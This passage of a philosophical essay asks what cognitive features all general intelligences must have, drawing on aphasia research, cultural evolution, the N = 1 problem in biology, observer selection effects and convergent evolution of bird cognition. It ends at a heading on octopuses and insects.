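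Language is not enough for intelligence either. Fedorenko and colleagues point to people with brain damage who have full command of language but struggle to reason and solve problems. They also describe the multiple demand network, which is active during many kinds of difficult task and seems to matter for these abilities. Damage to it impairs fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This finding is much closer to the evidence required for a claim about all minds, but it concerns human anatomy. To generalise from it, one would have to say what the network does and then show that other minds need something that does the same.

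### Evidence that language helps

Larger studies of stroke patients seem to support the opposite conclusion. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) reports on 81 patients who had taken a card-sorting test. The examiner never states the sorting rule and changes it without warning. The 46 patients with aphasia completed 2.6 of 6 stages on average, and the 35 without it completed 4.4. In a group of 60 patients, those with aphasia also did worse at arranging pictures to tell a story, scoring 35 percent against 61 percent for those without it.

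These differences could come from other damage caused by the strokes rather than from the loss of language. The patients with aphasia had much larger injuries, about four times the volume in the picture study. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for injury size, but this doesn't fully account for location, and the language areas lie close to areas that support reasoning. The strokes may also impair other abilities. *Non-Verbal Working Memory in Post-Stroke Motor Aphasia* reports that patients with aphasia did worse than a comparison group at remembering things they had touched or seen, although the groups did not differ in intelligence.

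Baldo and colleagues have a good reply to the single-patient studies, however. They argue that those patients had lost grammar but kept much of the rest of language. The three men who did arithmetic, for example, matched 60 or 61 of 66 spoken words to the right pictures. The patients may still have been able to talk to themselves in some way. In the card-sorting study, the seven patients with the worst comprehension completed one stage or none, while many patients with poor grammar but better comprehension did well. Baldo and colleagues also note that PH, who reasoned very well about beliefs, did badly at card sorting.

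There is strong evidence that adults can reason without grammar, and weaker evidence that they can reason without word meanings. *Tailored automatic speech recognition in global aphasia with dysarthria* describes a 34-year-old with global aphasia, which affects both speaking and understanding. The patient scored 43 out of 60 on a standard test of non-verbal reasoning. This case may add to the evidence, but the study was about speech-recognition software and was not designed to test whether thought needs language.

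The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Fedorenko and colleagues deny that any kind of thinking tested so far requires language. Baldo and colleagues claim only that language helps with reasoning. They cite experiments in which repeating irrelevant words impaired healthy people's reasoning much more than tapping a rhythm did, which suggests that talking to oneself is useful. But the benefit varies between people. In one study they mention, inner speech helped European Americans with non-verbal reasoning but hindered East Asian Americans on some tasks. Language could easily help many adults reason without being necessary for any of them.

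The answer also depends on what counts as language. Watumull's *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, argues that language creates thoughts rather than expressing them, and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. If "language" here means the words and sentences of English, the claim is hard to reconcile with patients who solve new problems but cannot understand a simple sentence. But it might mean something more abstract, such as an ability to combine symbols into larger structures. Varley and colleagues say their results could mean that arithmetic and grammar have separate mechanisms for handling structure, or that they share one and the injury cut off only the words from it.

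If the second explanation is right, structured representation would be a more interesting candidate for a universal feature. An extraterrestrial might have no language and nobody to talk to, yet still need to represent that one thing is inside another, or that A did something to B. The aphasia studies are evidence that a mind can do without natural language, but they leave open whether it could do without structured representations of any kind, because the patients evidently still had some.

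### Growing up without language

All these patients learned language long before they lost it. The British Psychological Society pointed out that the arithmetic study's results don't rule out that people need language to acquire mathematical ability. One of the three men, S.O., had been a university professor with advanced mathematical skills. He had presumably spent decades hearing and reading explanations, and a stroke could remove his grammar without removing what he had learned through it. Varley and colleagues accept that number words may help children form ideas of number, and Kean and colleagues say that their study doesn't address how children learn to reason.

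One way to test this is to study people who never had a language. Some deaf children come close, because they cannot hear speech and their hearing parents do not know how to sign. Fedorenko and colleagues report that these children suffer real harm and that some kinds of reasoning develop late. They can still learn mathematics, reason about relations between things and build detailed knowledge of the world. Complex thought therefore seems possible for someone who grows up without much language.

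The case of a woman known as Chelsea is less encouraging. She was born with severe hearing loss in a rural area, and nobody treated it until she was 32. She grew up in a supportive family, did chores, looked after younger siblings, and communicated by pointing, gesturing and miming. After she got hearing aids, she learned many words but very little grammar. Baldo and colleagues report tests from when she was 32 to 41. She was average or better at spotting what was missing from a picture and at copying patterns with coloured blocks. On a puzzle test, she solved every problem that required completing a visual pattern, but only 20 percent of those that required working out how several shapes were related. She also consistently failed to arrange pictures into a story.

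Baldo and colleagues take this as evidence that language supports reasoning. They argue that lack of schooling would have lowered all of Chelsea's scores, not just some. But schooling might well help more with abstract puzzles than with noticing a missing part of a familiar object. Her parents, who left school after the sixth and ninth grades, scored in the normal range, but they had both some schooling and a language. Chelsea went without so much at once that we can't tell from her case which lack lowered her scores.

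Even if we knew that the lack of language was the cause, language could have mattered in two ways. Perhaps relational reasoning develops only in a mind that can put relations into words. Experiments give this some support, since children and chimpanzees did better on relational problems after they learned a word or symbol for "same". Or perhaps language mattered to Chelsea's development mainly because other people use it to pass on information, including the information that certain puzzles have a certain kind of solution. Another mind might get the same information without language.

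### Acquiring intelligence and exercising it

A feature can therefore be necessary at one time but not at another. People need a feature to *exercise* intelligence if losing it as adults would take their intelligence away. They need it to *acquire* intelligence if growing up without it would keep their intelligence from developing, even if losing it later would do no harm. The aphasia studies are evidence about exercise, and cases like Chelsea's are evidence about acquisition. So finding that adults with aphasia keep an ability doesn't show whether they needed language to acquire it.

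This matters for claims about other minds because those minds may acquire their abilities differently. Griffiths pointed out that engineers can copy what one machine has learned into another. The copy has never learned anything itself, so it doesn't need whatever made the original's learning possible. Even if humans couldn't acquire their intelligence without language, it wouldn't follow that every intelligent being must have learned a language or had a childhood of any kind.

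A cognitive feature can also be necessary for a society without being necessary for each of its members. The three men in the arithmetic study could still use Arabic numerals without being able to understand a sentence. But other people had to devise and teach that notation, and it is hard to imagine them doing so without language. The study therefore shows what individuals without language can do with a notation they inherited. It doesn't show what people could do if nobody had ever had language, since the notation might then never have existed.

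*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page from the website If Anyone Builds It, compares humans with falcons and sperm whales. A falcon would drown in the sea and a whale can't fly, but people have built machines that carry them faster than a falcon and deeper than a sperm whale. It attributes this to the versatility of human minds, and proposes judging how general a mind is by how much it learns rather than how much it knows. That is a reasonable test for an individual, but it took many generations of people to get from bare hands to a submarine. The example therefore doesn't show how much of the achievement is due to each person's ability.

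### Larger capacity or accumulated culture

There are two main accounts of where human intelligence comes from. Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi (who also co-wrote the review on language) attribute most of it to the individual brain. In a 2024 paper, summarised in Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, they reject "silver bullet" theories, which hold that a single new ability, such as tool use or social reasoning, set humans apart. They reviewed earlier research on simple tasks and found that people did better than other animals at virtually all of them, from remembering images to solving analogies. They attribute this to a greater human capacity to process information of every kind.

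Cantlon and Piantadosi also give mathematical results to show that small differences in memory can produce large differences in ability. Simple arithmetic illustrates how this could happen. A mind that can consider ten yes-or-no facts at once can distinguish 1,024 situations, since each fact doubles the number. With twelve facts it can distinguish 4,096, so a fifth more capacity lets it respond differently to four times as many situations.

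The account fits what Fedorenko and colleagues say about the human brain, in which several networks for different kinds of thinking have expanded, not only the language network. But some of what looks like a larger capacity in humans than in animals may be the effect of practice, since nearly all the people in these experiments grew up among other people, with words, pictures and games. A general capacity is also difficult to measure separately from performance on the tasks it is supposed to explain.

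On the other account, human intelligence depends mostly on cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what it inherits. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and the psychologist Michael Tomasello are among its best-known defenders. Fedorenko and colleagues also give culture a large role. They think language transformed the species by letting people pass on what they had learned, and that human success would have been unlikely without this, even though individuals can think without language.

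Small differences can have large effects here too. Suppose that each generation adds ten inventions to its stock and then passes on a fixed share of the total. The stock will level off at 20 inventions if each generation passes on half, at 100 if it passes on 90 percent, and at 1,000 if it passes on 99 percent. The three societies are equally inventive and differ only in how reliably they pass inventions on. So we can't use the large gap between what humans and other apes have achieved to decide which account is right, because under either one a small initial difference could produce it.

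### A human alone

The accounts have different implications for a person who grows up without access to anything other people have learned. (An adult castaway would be a poor test because he would bring his culture with him, much as S.O. kept his mathematics.) If the capacity account is right, each human brain has the extra capacity. The isolated person would know very little, but given the same experience as a chimpanzee, she should learn faster and solve new problems that involve more things at once. If most of the human advantage comes from cumulative culture, her lead over the chimpanzee should be much smaller, because she would have only what one person can discover in a lifetime, even if she had a great talent for learning from others.

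Nobody can run this experiment. A human infant would not survive alone, and a child who somehow did would suffer from much more than a lack of information. Chelsea's case is only a partial substitute, since she lived with her family and could watch what they did. Her trouble with relational puzzles is some evidence against the idea that a healthy human brain is enough. A defender of the capacity account could reply that capacity needs suitable experience to develop, but the account would then make a less definite prediction about anyone who grew up alone.

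The two accounts may also both be partly right. A larger memory makes it easier to copy complicated techniques accurately, and it is more useful when there are more techniques to learn. Carnegie Mellon University describes the human difference as an ability to process and share large amounts of information, which includes part of each account. If memory and culture each increase the effect of the other, there may be no definite share of human intelligence that is due to culture.

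Even if human achievements depend mostly on cumulative culture, it would not follow that every mind needs a society to achieve as much. People need successors because they die after a few decades, and most of what they know is lost. A single mind that lived for ten thousand years and forgot little could improve on its own earlier inventions. It would need some way to keep its results and build on them, but it might never need to explain them to anyone.

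## What a single example can support

Even a complete list of the features that human intelligence depends on would describe only one kind of mind. Billions of people count as a single example because they all inherited their brains from the same ancestors. Every human mind may have some feature simply because one ancient population had it. Philosophers of biology face the same difficulty when they generalize about life, and call it the N = 1 problem, where N is the number of examples.

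### One example of life

All known life on Earth descends from one common ancestor. Cleland (2019), in *Challenges for a Universal Theory of Life*, therefore treats it as a single example and denies that anyone can safely generalise from it to life everywhere. For nearly two thousand years, natural philosophers believed that living things regularly arose from non-living matter. If they had been right, each new origin would have been a separate chance to check what life requires.

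She also has scientific reasons to suspect the example is unrepresentative. Biochemists have established that life could differ from ours at the molecular level, and astrobiologists have explored how it might work with elements other than carbon. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, mention bacteria that researchers induced to bond carbon to silicon, which life on Earth does not do naturally.

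In *Is a General Theory of Life Possible?* (2013), Cleland also argues that general principles of life are more likely to turn up among single-celled microbes than among plants and animals, which theorists have usually taken as their models. Microbes are older, tougher and more diverse, while plants and animals are rare and fairly recent forms of life. Humans are a rare and recent kind of mind too, which suggests looking for general principles of mind in simpler animals. The parallel is imperfect because a bacterium is as fully alive as a horse, but a flatworm is far less generally intelligent than a person. Studying flatworms could therefore show us what any mind needs without showing us what general intelligence needs.

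Cleland shows how badly a single example can mislead by imagining a scientist who has to work out the essential features of mammals from zebras alone. The scientist might conclude that mammals have stripes and hooves, and dismiss mammary glands because only half the zebras have them.

### Mariscal's test

The philosopher Carlos Mariscal replies to Cleland in "Universal biology", a chapter of *The Impact of Discovering Life Beyond Earth* (ed. Steven Dick, 2015). He thinks having only one example is a reason to be careful, but not to give up. He proposes asking why a generalisation is true instead of how many cases support it. If the explanation doesn't depend on any accident of Earth's history, we can expect the generalisation to hold elsewhere.

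One of the two claims Mariscal compares is that all life uses the genetic code, the rule by which cells translate groups of three DNA letters into amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Francis Crick argued in 1968 that organisms share this code because they share ancestors. Once cells depended on it, a change would have put the wrong amino acids into many proteins, often killing the organism. Mariscal likens this to swapping the "e" and "r" keys on a keyboard, which garbles every message typed afterwards. Later research found that 99.97 percent of the alternative codes are less robust than ours, so the code is not a pure accident. But thousands of others would be just as good, and life with a different start might have evolved one of them.

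The other claim is that heredity is digital, meaning that organisms pass on information in separate symbols rather than in continuously varying quantities. Suppose someone photocopies a poem, then keeps photocopying each new copy. Specks build up until nobody can read it. A typist who retypes the poem each time can avoid this, because a slightly smudged "a" is still recognisable as an "a" and comes out clean in the next copy. Any life that reproduces indefinitely faces the same problem, so it should need a digital code, whatever chemicals it uses. We would be surprised to find life on Mars without one, though not to find that its code differed from ours.

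Mariscal's general rule is that a claim reaches only as far as the least general justification it relies on. He sorts justifications into six grades and labels them with vowels. They concern life, but claims about minds fit them too:

| Grade | What the claim rests on | A claim about minds of this grade |
|---|---|---|
| a | Logic, mathematics and probability | A mind that keeps nothing from the past can't distinguish two pasts that led to the same present |
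| e | The laws of physics and chemistry | Every physical memory has a limited capacity |
| i | The principles of evolution | Evolved minds tend to want things that helped their ancestors reproduce |
| o | The initial state of the universe or planet | Brains on Earth work in a watery fluid |
| u | Later accidents of history | Mammals have a layered cortex |
| y | Other conditions that hold at the time | Most adults can read |

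Mariscal accepts a biological claim as universal if it involves evolution and does not rely on accidents of Earth's history. But a claim about all possible minds has to rest on logic and physics alone, because a machine need not have evolved. A justification of grade i therefore covers only evolved minds.

This gives Mariscal an answer to the zebra example. Only common ancestry unites the mammals, so what they all share is a historical accident, and one species is a poor guide to it. The scientist could still learn something general from zebras, such as how animals that face similar pressures are likely to adapt. Mariscal also argues that some facts about life on Earth plainly don't have local explanations. Large predators are rare, for example, because of how energy passes along the food chain. Anyone who thinks this is peculiar to Earth would have to explain every instance by something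 other than evolution or thermodynamics.

His answer shows that a single example can support some general claims, though they may not be the ones we hoped for. The answer also assumes that we have grouped the right things together. Cleland points out that some alchemists classed certain acids as kinds of water because they were clear liquids that dissolved things. Nobody could have found the essence of water by studying that group. "General intelligence" avoids this problem because it is defined by what a mind can do, not by what it is made of, which makes it more like "solvent" than "water". Some general claims about solvents are true, though fewer than about water.

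### Two claims about memory

There is an argument that every general intelligence needs some memory. An agent with no memory can respond only to what it observes now, so it can't treat two situations differently if they look the same. If they call for different actions because of what happened earlier, the agent can't reliably do well in both. Legg and Hutter's playground slide is an environment of this sort. A general intelligence has to cope with a wide range of environments, and it would be strange for that range to exclude every environment where something important can go out of sight.

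This argument uses logic and one modest assumption about environments, with no facts about people, so it applies to a very wide range of possible minds. But it establishes very little about what their memory is like. A mind could carry information forward by writing notes or leaving a scent trail. It might have nothing that corresponds to the human division between short-term and long-term memory.

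The claim that every general intelligence needs a short-term store of about human size also rests partly on general reasons. Physics limits every store, and keeping more items active presumably takes more energy. These are reasons to expect some limit, but we can't infer its size from them. To explain the size of the human limit, we would need facts about neurons, our ancestors' lives and the brains they inherited. Those facts are historical, which is Mariscal's grade u, so the claim covers only humans and perhaps their close relatives. The general claim about memory is like the claim about digital heredity, while the claim about human-sized stores is like the one about the genetic code.

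One could strengthen the second claim by arguing that a small store makes learning easier, perhaps by forcing a learner to begin with simple patterns. That might well be true of children. Extending it to all minds would require showing that the best size is roughly the same whatever a mind is made of and whatever it has to learn, and it is hard to see why it would be.

The test depends on how well we understand the reasons, which Mariscal admits we can get wrong. Allen Newell's list of the abilities involved in chess seemed to be based on the nature of the game but was based on how people play it. This mistake is easy to make when humans are the only example, because failing to think of another way to do something feels much like knowing there isn't one.

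### How far one case moves the odds

The number of examples still matters when we don't know why a feature is there. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how much. Let F be some cognitive feature. Hypothesis U says that all general intelligences have F, and hypothesis C says that half of them do. Suppose one of these is true, and that we start by giving U a probability of 0.2 and C a probability of 0.8. We then pick one general intelligence at random and find that it has F. This was certain to happen if U is true and had a chance of one half if C is true, so the new probability of U is:

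(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3

The example supports U, but C is still twice as likely. If the rival hypothesis were instead that only 2 percent of general intelligences have F, the same observation would raise the probability of U from 0.2 to about 0.93. A single random example is therefore strong evidence that a feature isn't rare, but much weaker evidence that it is universal.

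The starting probability must not already be based on the example. If someone gives U a probability of 0.2 because F is so useful to people, and then raises it because people have F, they have counted the human case twice. This is difficult to avoid because almost everyone already knows about humans when they first form an opinion about minds.

A more serious problem is that nobody picked humans at random. Suppose half of all general intelligences manage perfectly well without F, but none of them could ask which features matter to all minds. F might be language, or an interest in abstract questions. Anyone who asks will then find F in their own kind, whether U or C is true. The observation has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, and U stays where it was:

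(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2

This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain kinds of mind can make the observation. It resembles a telephone survey that asks people whether they own a telephone. Burock argues in *Antropocentric Bias* that the sampling reasoning in such cases also applies to inanimate objects, so it need not be mysterious.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, apply the idea to the evolution of intelligence. Perhaps human-level intelligence eventually evolves on most planets with life, or perhaps on only one in 10^1000. Either way, every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. On this reasoning, we can't infer from our own existence whether intelligence evolves easily.

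Echolocation is different, because people could have existed on a planet where no animal had it. Shulman and Bostrom imagine someone who at first thinks two hypotheses are equally likely: that echolocation evolves on 1 percent of planets like ours, or that it evolves on all of them. Finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

The human example provides the least evidence about the abilities that people need in order to study minds, such as language and abstract thought, which are also the abilities that people most often propose as universal. It provides more evidence about features that an inquirer could do without, such as a short-term memory store of human size. Finding one in ourselves is slight evidence that such stores are common. But the starting probability that *all* general intelligences have one should be very low, because so little justifies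 that claim.

### A dispute about the calculation

Whether U stays at 0.2 depends on how one accounts for observer selection effects. Shulman and Bostrom describe two main approaches. Under the first, the Self-Sampling Assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random sample from their reference class, the group of observers they could have belonged to. U stays at 0.2 if that group includes only minds able to ask the question. If it includes every general intelligence, the human case is a random draw again and U rises to one third.

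The second approach adds the Self-Indication Assumption, under which observers treat their own existence as evidence that many observers exist. Suppose there are equally many general intelligences under both hypotheses. All of them can ask the question if U is true, but only half can if C is true. Since twice as many can ask it under U, the odds of U double from 1:4 to 1:2, and its probability rises to one third.

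Philosophers have not settled which approach is right. The Self-Indication Assumption has the advantage of making the choice of reference class largely irrelevant, but it can overwhelm almost any other evidence. Suppose our other evidence made it a trillion trillion times as likely that intelligence is extraordinarily hard to evolve as that it is easy. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who accepts the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is not that hard. That is a lot to conclude from one's own existence, so leaving U at 0.2 seems more cautious.

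### Why more cases would help

Further cases could get around the difficulty if we could find them whether or not they had F. Suppose we find three more general intelligences, each of which developed independently, and all three have F. If C is true, the chance of this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. Starting again from 0.2, the probability of U becomes:

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.125) = 0.2 / 0.3 = 2/3

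A single clear case without F would reduce U to zero, because U allows no exceptions. For the case to be clear, we would have to be sure that the mind was generally intelligent and that it lacked F, rather than having it in a form we failed to recognise.

The cases also have to be independent. A machine that learned F from human writing mostly repeats the human example. Animals that evolved F separately from humans are more useful, because people could have existed and asked this question even if those animals had never evolved F.

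Even when cases are independent, it takes many of them to distinguish "all" from "nearly all". If the rival hypothesis were that 90 percent of general intelligences have F, three more cases with F would raise the probability of U only from 0.2 to about 0.26, and it would take twenty to reach two thirds. An argument like the one about digital heredity can support the claim that a feature has no exceptions better than a long list of examples can.

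### Whether humans are typical

Some philosophers rely on the human example much more confidently because they see no reason to think humans are unusual. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) use this idea to argue that intelligent aliens would probably have conscious experiences.

They call a being behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, judged purely by how it behaves. They assume that such beings have evolved, or will evolve, at least a thousand times in the observable universe, which is about once per billion galaxies. If humans were the only ones with experiences, we would be inexplicably lucky, much as if the Earth happened to sit at the exact centre of the universe. So unless evidence turns up to the contrary, they argue, we should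 assume that we aren't special in this way. (They make an exception for machines designed to mimic people, because the design already explains why such machines seem conscious.)

On its own, this shows only that consciousness isn't rare. Schwitzgebel and Pober compare the reasoning to poker, where a royal flush in a single draw arouses suspicion but two pairs could easily be chance. In their paper on substrates, they judge that humans would be strikingly lucky if only 2 percent of behaviourally sophisticated species were conscious, and less so if 20 percent were. That agrees with the Bayesian calculation, in which one random example was strong evidence against rarity but only weak evidence for universality. To attribute consciousness by default to all behaviourally sophisticated aliens, they must also assume that any division between conscious and unconscious aliens would coincide with some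 other important difference between them.

Extending the argument to other features is harder. Schwitzgebel and Pober note that if it worked for every property, we should be surprised that there aren't more ten-fingered boulders. They therefore restrict it to properties that are "few and special". A property might be special because it matters to someone's goals, because it is intuitively striking, or because a short description of it captures a lot of information. Consciousness is plausibly special in all three ways, but a short-term memory store of a particular size isn't plausibly special in any of them.

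Language and long-term planning are less clear cases. They seem striking, but perhaps only to creatures who have and value them. A species that navigates by the Earth's magnetic field might be more impressed by that ability. Schwitzgebel and Pober also already include complex communication and goal-seeking in what they mean by behavioural sophistication, so assuming that humans are typical of beings who communicate can't show that all general intelligences communicate.

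The idea that humans aren't special is also ambiguous. It could mean that other intelligent beings have what we have, or that what we have is just one of many ways to do the same job. In the case of language, we would expect aliens to talk on the first reading, but on the second they may have something quite different that works just as well. Schwitzgebel and Pober seem to rely on both readings. They expect aliens to be conscious like us, but they also expect them to have different strengths and weaknesses, and they warn against insisting that alien intelligence look too much like ours. So for any particular feature, we need some other reason to choose between the readings.

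Schwitzgebel and Pober offer a reason of this kind for long-term memory. Philosophers have imagined machines called Blockheads that behave exactly like an intelligent organism but lack the mental processes behind its behaviour. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that such machines could never evolve, because the obvious way to act reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. The argument is plausible, but it depends on what certain behaviour requires and on how evolution works, not on humans being typical. By Mariscal's test, it therefore covers evolved minds but would need more support to cover engineered ones.

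### Objections to the Copernican argument

One objection that Schwitzgebel and Pober answer is that aliens might lack consciousness but have some other property that gives their lives just as much meaning, a possibility they connect with the philosopher Geoffrey Lee. They reply that the principle could then refer to whatever these properties have in common. This preserves the principle but makes it less specific. The same reply about language would leave us with only the claim that aliens have something that does for them what language does for us.

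Another objection concerns the comparison group. Humans are obviously special among things that contain carbon, since most of those are not conscious. Schwitzgebel and Pober answer that the principle applies only where we have no evidence that we differ from the rest of the group. This rules out comparisons with lumps of coal, but a selection effect remains. If only conscious beings count as observers, every observer is conscious by definition, so no observer is lucky to be conscious. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that this definition would make the principle useless for their purpose, and they define observers by behaviour instead.

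That definition makes some sense for consciousness, because an alien with no experiences might still ask aloud whether it was conscious. A critic could reply that producing the words isn't the same as wondering. The definition is less useful for language, because a mind without language couldn't produce the words.

Ned Block has a more basic objection to the reasoning. According to Pober and Schwitzgebel, he holds that we have sufficient grounds to attribute consciousness to something nonhuman only if it resembles humans at the right level of functional or biological detail. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, criticizing an older argument about replacing neurons one by one with silicon chips, stress how much that detail may matter. Nitric oxide, for instance, passes through cell membranes and affects structures inside the neuron, which a chip would have to reproduce. Pober and Schwitzgebel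 accept that human-like consciousness may need something very like human neurons, but they deny that this rules out other kinds of consciousness.

Block's objection has less force against claims about memory or planning, because we can often find out whether a mind remembers or plans by watching what it does, even if it is built quite differently from us. There is no agreed outward test for consciousness, so resemblance to humans may seem to be our only evidence of it.

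### The first species over the threshold

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that humans are typical in intelligence. If large numbers of conscious, superintelligent machines ever existed, they would make up most of the conscious observers in history, and humans would be unusual. Pereira takes this as a reason to doubt that such machines will exist. He answers the objection that they would not be conscious by arguing that individual neurons also fire blindly, yet humans are conscious. But a citizen of ancient Rome could have used similar reasoning to conclude that the human population would never reach billions. Defenders of such arguments can say that most people who reason this way will be right, since most people don't live early in history. That defence does little to support the argument if we have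 independent reason to think that we are early.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in organism.earth's collection of his quotations). He argues that we filled that niche because we got there first, not because we are especially well adapted to it. He also sees no reason to suppose that humans have reached the highest ability possible for a biological system.

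The idea is plausible because brains evolve slowly and technology can develop quickly. A lineage that gradually becomes more intelligent will start to build a civilisation soon after it is able to, long before evolution makes it much cleverer.

Human history doesn't fit this picture perfectly, because people with brains much like ours lived for more than 100,000 years before anyone farmed. The last obstacle may have been climate, population size or the stock of inherited techniques. If so, human brains could have been above the minimum for a long time. "Stupidest" also implies a single scale of intelligence. A species with a better memory than ours but no hands, or no interest in its neighbours, might never build anything. A safer version of Bostrom's claim is that humans are probably not far above the minimum for a species with our other advantages.

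Even this version makes it risky to treat human features as typical. Humans might be an ordinary example of the first technological species on a planet and still be near the bottom of the range for all general intelligences, which includes any more capable species or machines that come later. We should therefore expect humans to be low rather than average on features that vary in quantity, such as how many items a mind can hold at once or how fast it learns.

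More capable minds may or may not share the human features that aren't matters of quantity. Perhaps no species can start a civilisation without language, and more capable minds need it too. Or perhaps some human habits are ways of coping with limited ability, as Griffiths thought subgoals were, and more capable minds would drop them. We might not learn which is true even from contact with a thousand other civilisations. If each was the first on its planet, they might all share the same habits because they had all only just become capable of starting a civilisation.

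## Evidence from animals that evolved intelligence separately

We know of no other civilisation to compare with ours, but several animal lineages on Earth evolved intelligence separately from humans. Evidence from crows, dolphins and octopuses is mostly free of the observer selection effect that weakens the human example. However, these animals are all related to us, which limits what they can show about all possible minds.

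### Convergence and parallelism

Birds, bats and insects all have wings, but their last common ancestor had none. Their wings are an example of convergent evolution. *Cognition without Cortex*, a 2016 review of bird intelligence by Güntürkün and Bugnyar, defines this as the separate evolution of similar features in different lineages under similar selection pressures. In parallel evolution, lineages also evolve similar features separately, but from a similar inherited condition. Birds and bats, for example, both evolved wings from forelimbs inherited from four-limbed ancestors. Insects show that flying animals don't need forelimbs, though someone who compared only birds and bats might conclude that they do.

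Lineweaver (2007) argues in *Paleontological Tests* that even distant lineages share more than biologists usually allow for. Eyes evolved separately many times, but in animals that had been separate for only about 500 million years, after some 3,500 million years of shared ancestry. By his reckoning, they were independent for about 12 percent of their history. They inherited the same light-sensitive proteins and much of the same genetic machinery.

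Years of shared history are a poor measure of independence, though, because for most of that time the ancestors were single cells, with no heads or brains to pass on. It matters more whether the last common ancestor already had something that made the later feature likely.

In the earlier example, three independent cases raised the probability that all general intelligences have feature F, rather than half of them, from 0.2 to two thirds. Suppose instead that the three lineages inherited the same machinery, and that because of it either all of them evolve F or none does. If only half of general intelligences have F, the chance that all three of these do is then 0.5 instead of 0.125. The probability that F is universal therefore rises only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third, the same as it would after a single case. Real lineages fall somewhere between complete independence and complete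 dependence.

Shared ancestry doesn't weaken counterexamples in the same way. If related animals all have a feature, they may have inherited a tendency to evolve it. But if an animal has an ability without the feature, the ability doesn't require the feature, regardless of the animal's ancestry.

### Birds without a layered cortex

The lineages that led to mammals and birds separated about 300 million years ago. In mammals, the neocortex, a sheet of tissue that usually has six layers of cells, covers most of the forebrain. The corresponding part of a bird's brain consists of large clusters of cells without visible layers. A century ago, neuroanatomists assumed that advanced cognition depended on the cortex, so they concluded that birds were incapable of advanced cognition.

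Experiments on parrots and corvids (the family of crows, ravens and jays) have shown otherwise. In one test of self-control, an animal receives some food and can exchange it for something better if it waits. Güntürkün and Bugnyar report that crows and ravens waited for several minutes to get better food, while capuchin monkeys waited 40 seconds at most. When the reward was only a larger amount of food, the birds waited no more than 20 seconds, while chimpanzees and macaques waited three or four minutes.

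Other experiments test what an animal understands about its rivals. Ravens, which hide food and steal from each other's stores, respond differently to a competitor that knows where a store is than to one that doesn't. Chimpanzees and rhesus monkeys make the same distinction when they compete for food.

Relational matching is more abstract. An animal might see two identical shapes and then have to choose between a new pair of identical shapes and a new pair of different shapes. Orange-winged amazon parrots and a carrion crow succeeded at such tasks. Some capuchins and baboons also succeeded after intensive training, and the results for apes are mixed.

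Sceptics pointed out that much of the early evidence came from birds that store food. These birds might have evolved special skills for storing and stealing food that don't depend on general intelligence. Relational matching is hard to explain this way because it doesn't involve hiding food. Some also worried that experimenters were unintentionally giving birds the answers, especially in the case of Alex, a grey parrot who answered questions in English. Later researchers avoided this problem by testing Goffin's cockatoos on touchscreens, where the birds found the correct choices by ruling out wrong ones.

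Güntürkün and Bugnyar conclude that birds with brains of 5 to 20 grams can show capabilities identical to those of apes, whose brains weigh 275 to 500 grams. "Identical" is too strong because the results are uneven. For example, two out of five magpies passed a test of whether an animal recognises itself in a mirror, while New Caledonian crows and grey parrots showed no sign of recognising themselves. Güntürkün and Bugnyar also say that similar behaviour can come from different mental processes. But birds lack a six-layered cortex, so if a crow can wait for a better reward and match relations, neither ability requires one, even if birds don't match apes at everything.

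The evidence from birds refutes a claim about brain structure, that reasoning requires a layered cortex, but only up to the level of intelligence birds have reached. Birds cannot do calculus, so someone could still argue that human-level intelligence needs a layered cortex. But they would need a new argument, because the old one was that even much simpler reasoning depended on it.

### What bird and mammal brains have in common

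Evidence from birds supports the idea that a capable mind needs some way to hold information and use it to choose actions, wherever in the brain this happens. In mammals, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is important for planning and for working memory, which holds information for a short time while the animal uses it. In birds, the nidopallium caudolaterale, near the back of the forebrain, seems to have the same role. It combines information from the senses and connects to areas that control movement. Some of its cells stay active while a bird holds something in mind, as cells in a monkey's prefrontal cortex do. When researchers damage it, birds get worse at the kinds of task that depend on the prefrontal cortex in mammals.

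Bird and mammal brains are also wired more similarly than their appearance suggests. Researchers traced connections between cells in the areas of the bird brain that process sight and sound, and found three bands that resemble layers. One band receives signals from the senses and passes them, point by point, to the two above it, in columns that run across the bands. Similar circuits repeat throughout the mammalian cortex. Güntürkün and Bugnyar suggest that if birds and mammals evolved this arrangement separately, it could be computationally necessary for combining perception and action flexibly. They also think there are only a few ways to build a brain capable of complex cognition.

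Much depends on whether the similarities between bird and mammal brains evolved separately. The areas that control planning probably did, since they lie at opposite ends of the forebrain. The origin of the layer-like circuits is less clear. One comparison of over 5,000 genes in chickens and mice found few signs that particular regions of the two forebrains had a common origin, but a later study of more than 7,000 genes found broader similarities. If the circuits go back to an ancestor 300 million years ago, birds and mammals may share them because neither lineage had much chance to replace them.

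Researchers mapped the large-scale connections of the pigeon forebrain and found a network organised much like that of primates. Yet pigeons don't reason as well as ravens. Most birds and mammals can find an object after watching someone hide it, but corvids, parrots and apes are unusual because they can also keep track of it when it is moved while hidden. The layout that pigeons share with ravens can't explain why ravens reason better. It may still be necessary for complex cognition, but it isn't sufficient.

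### Octopuses and insects

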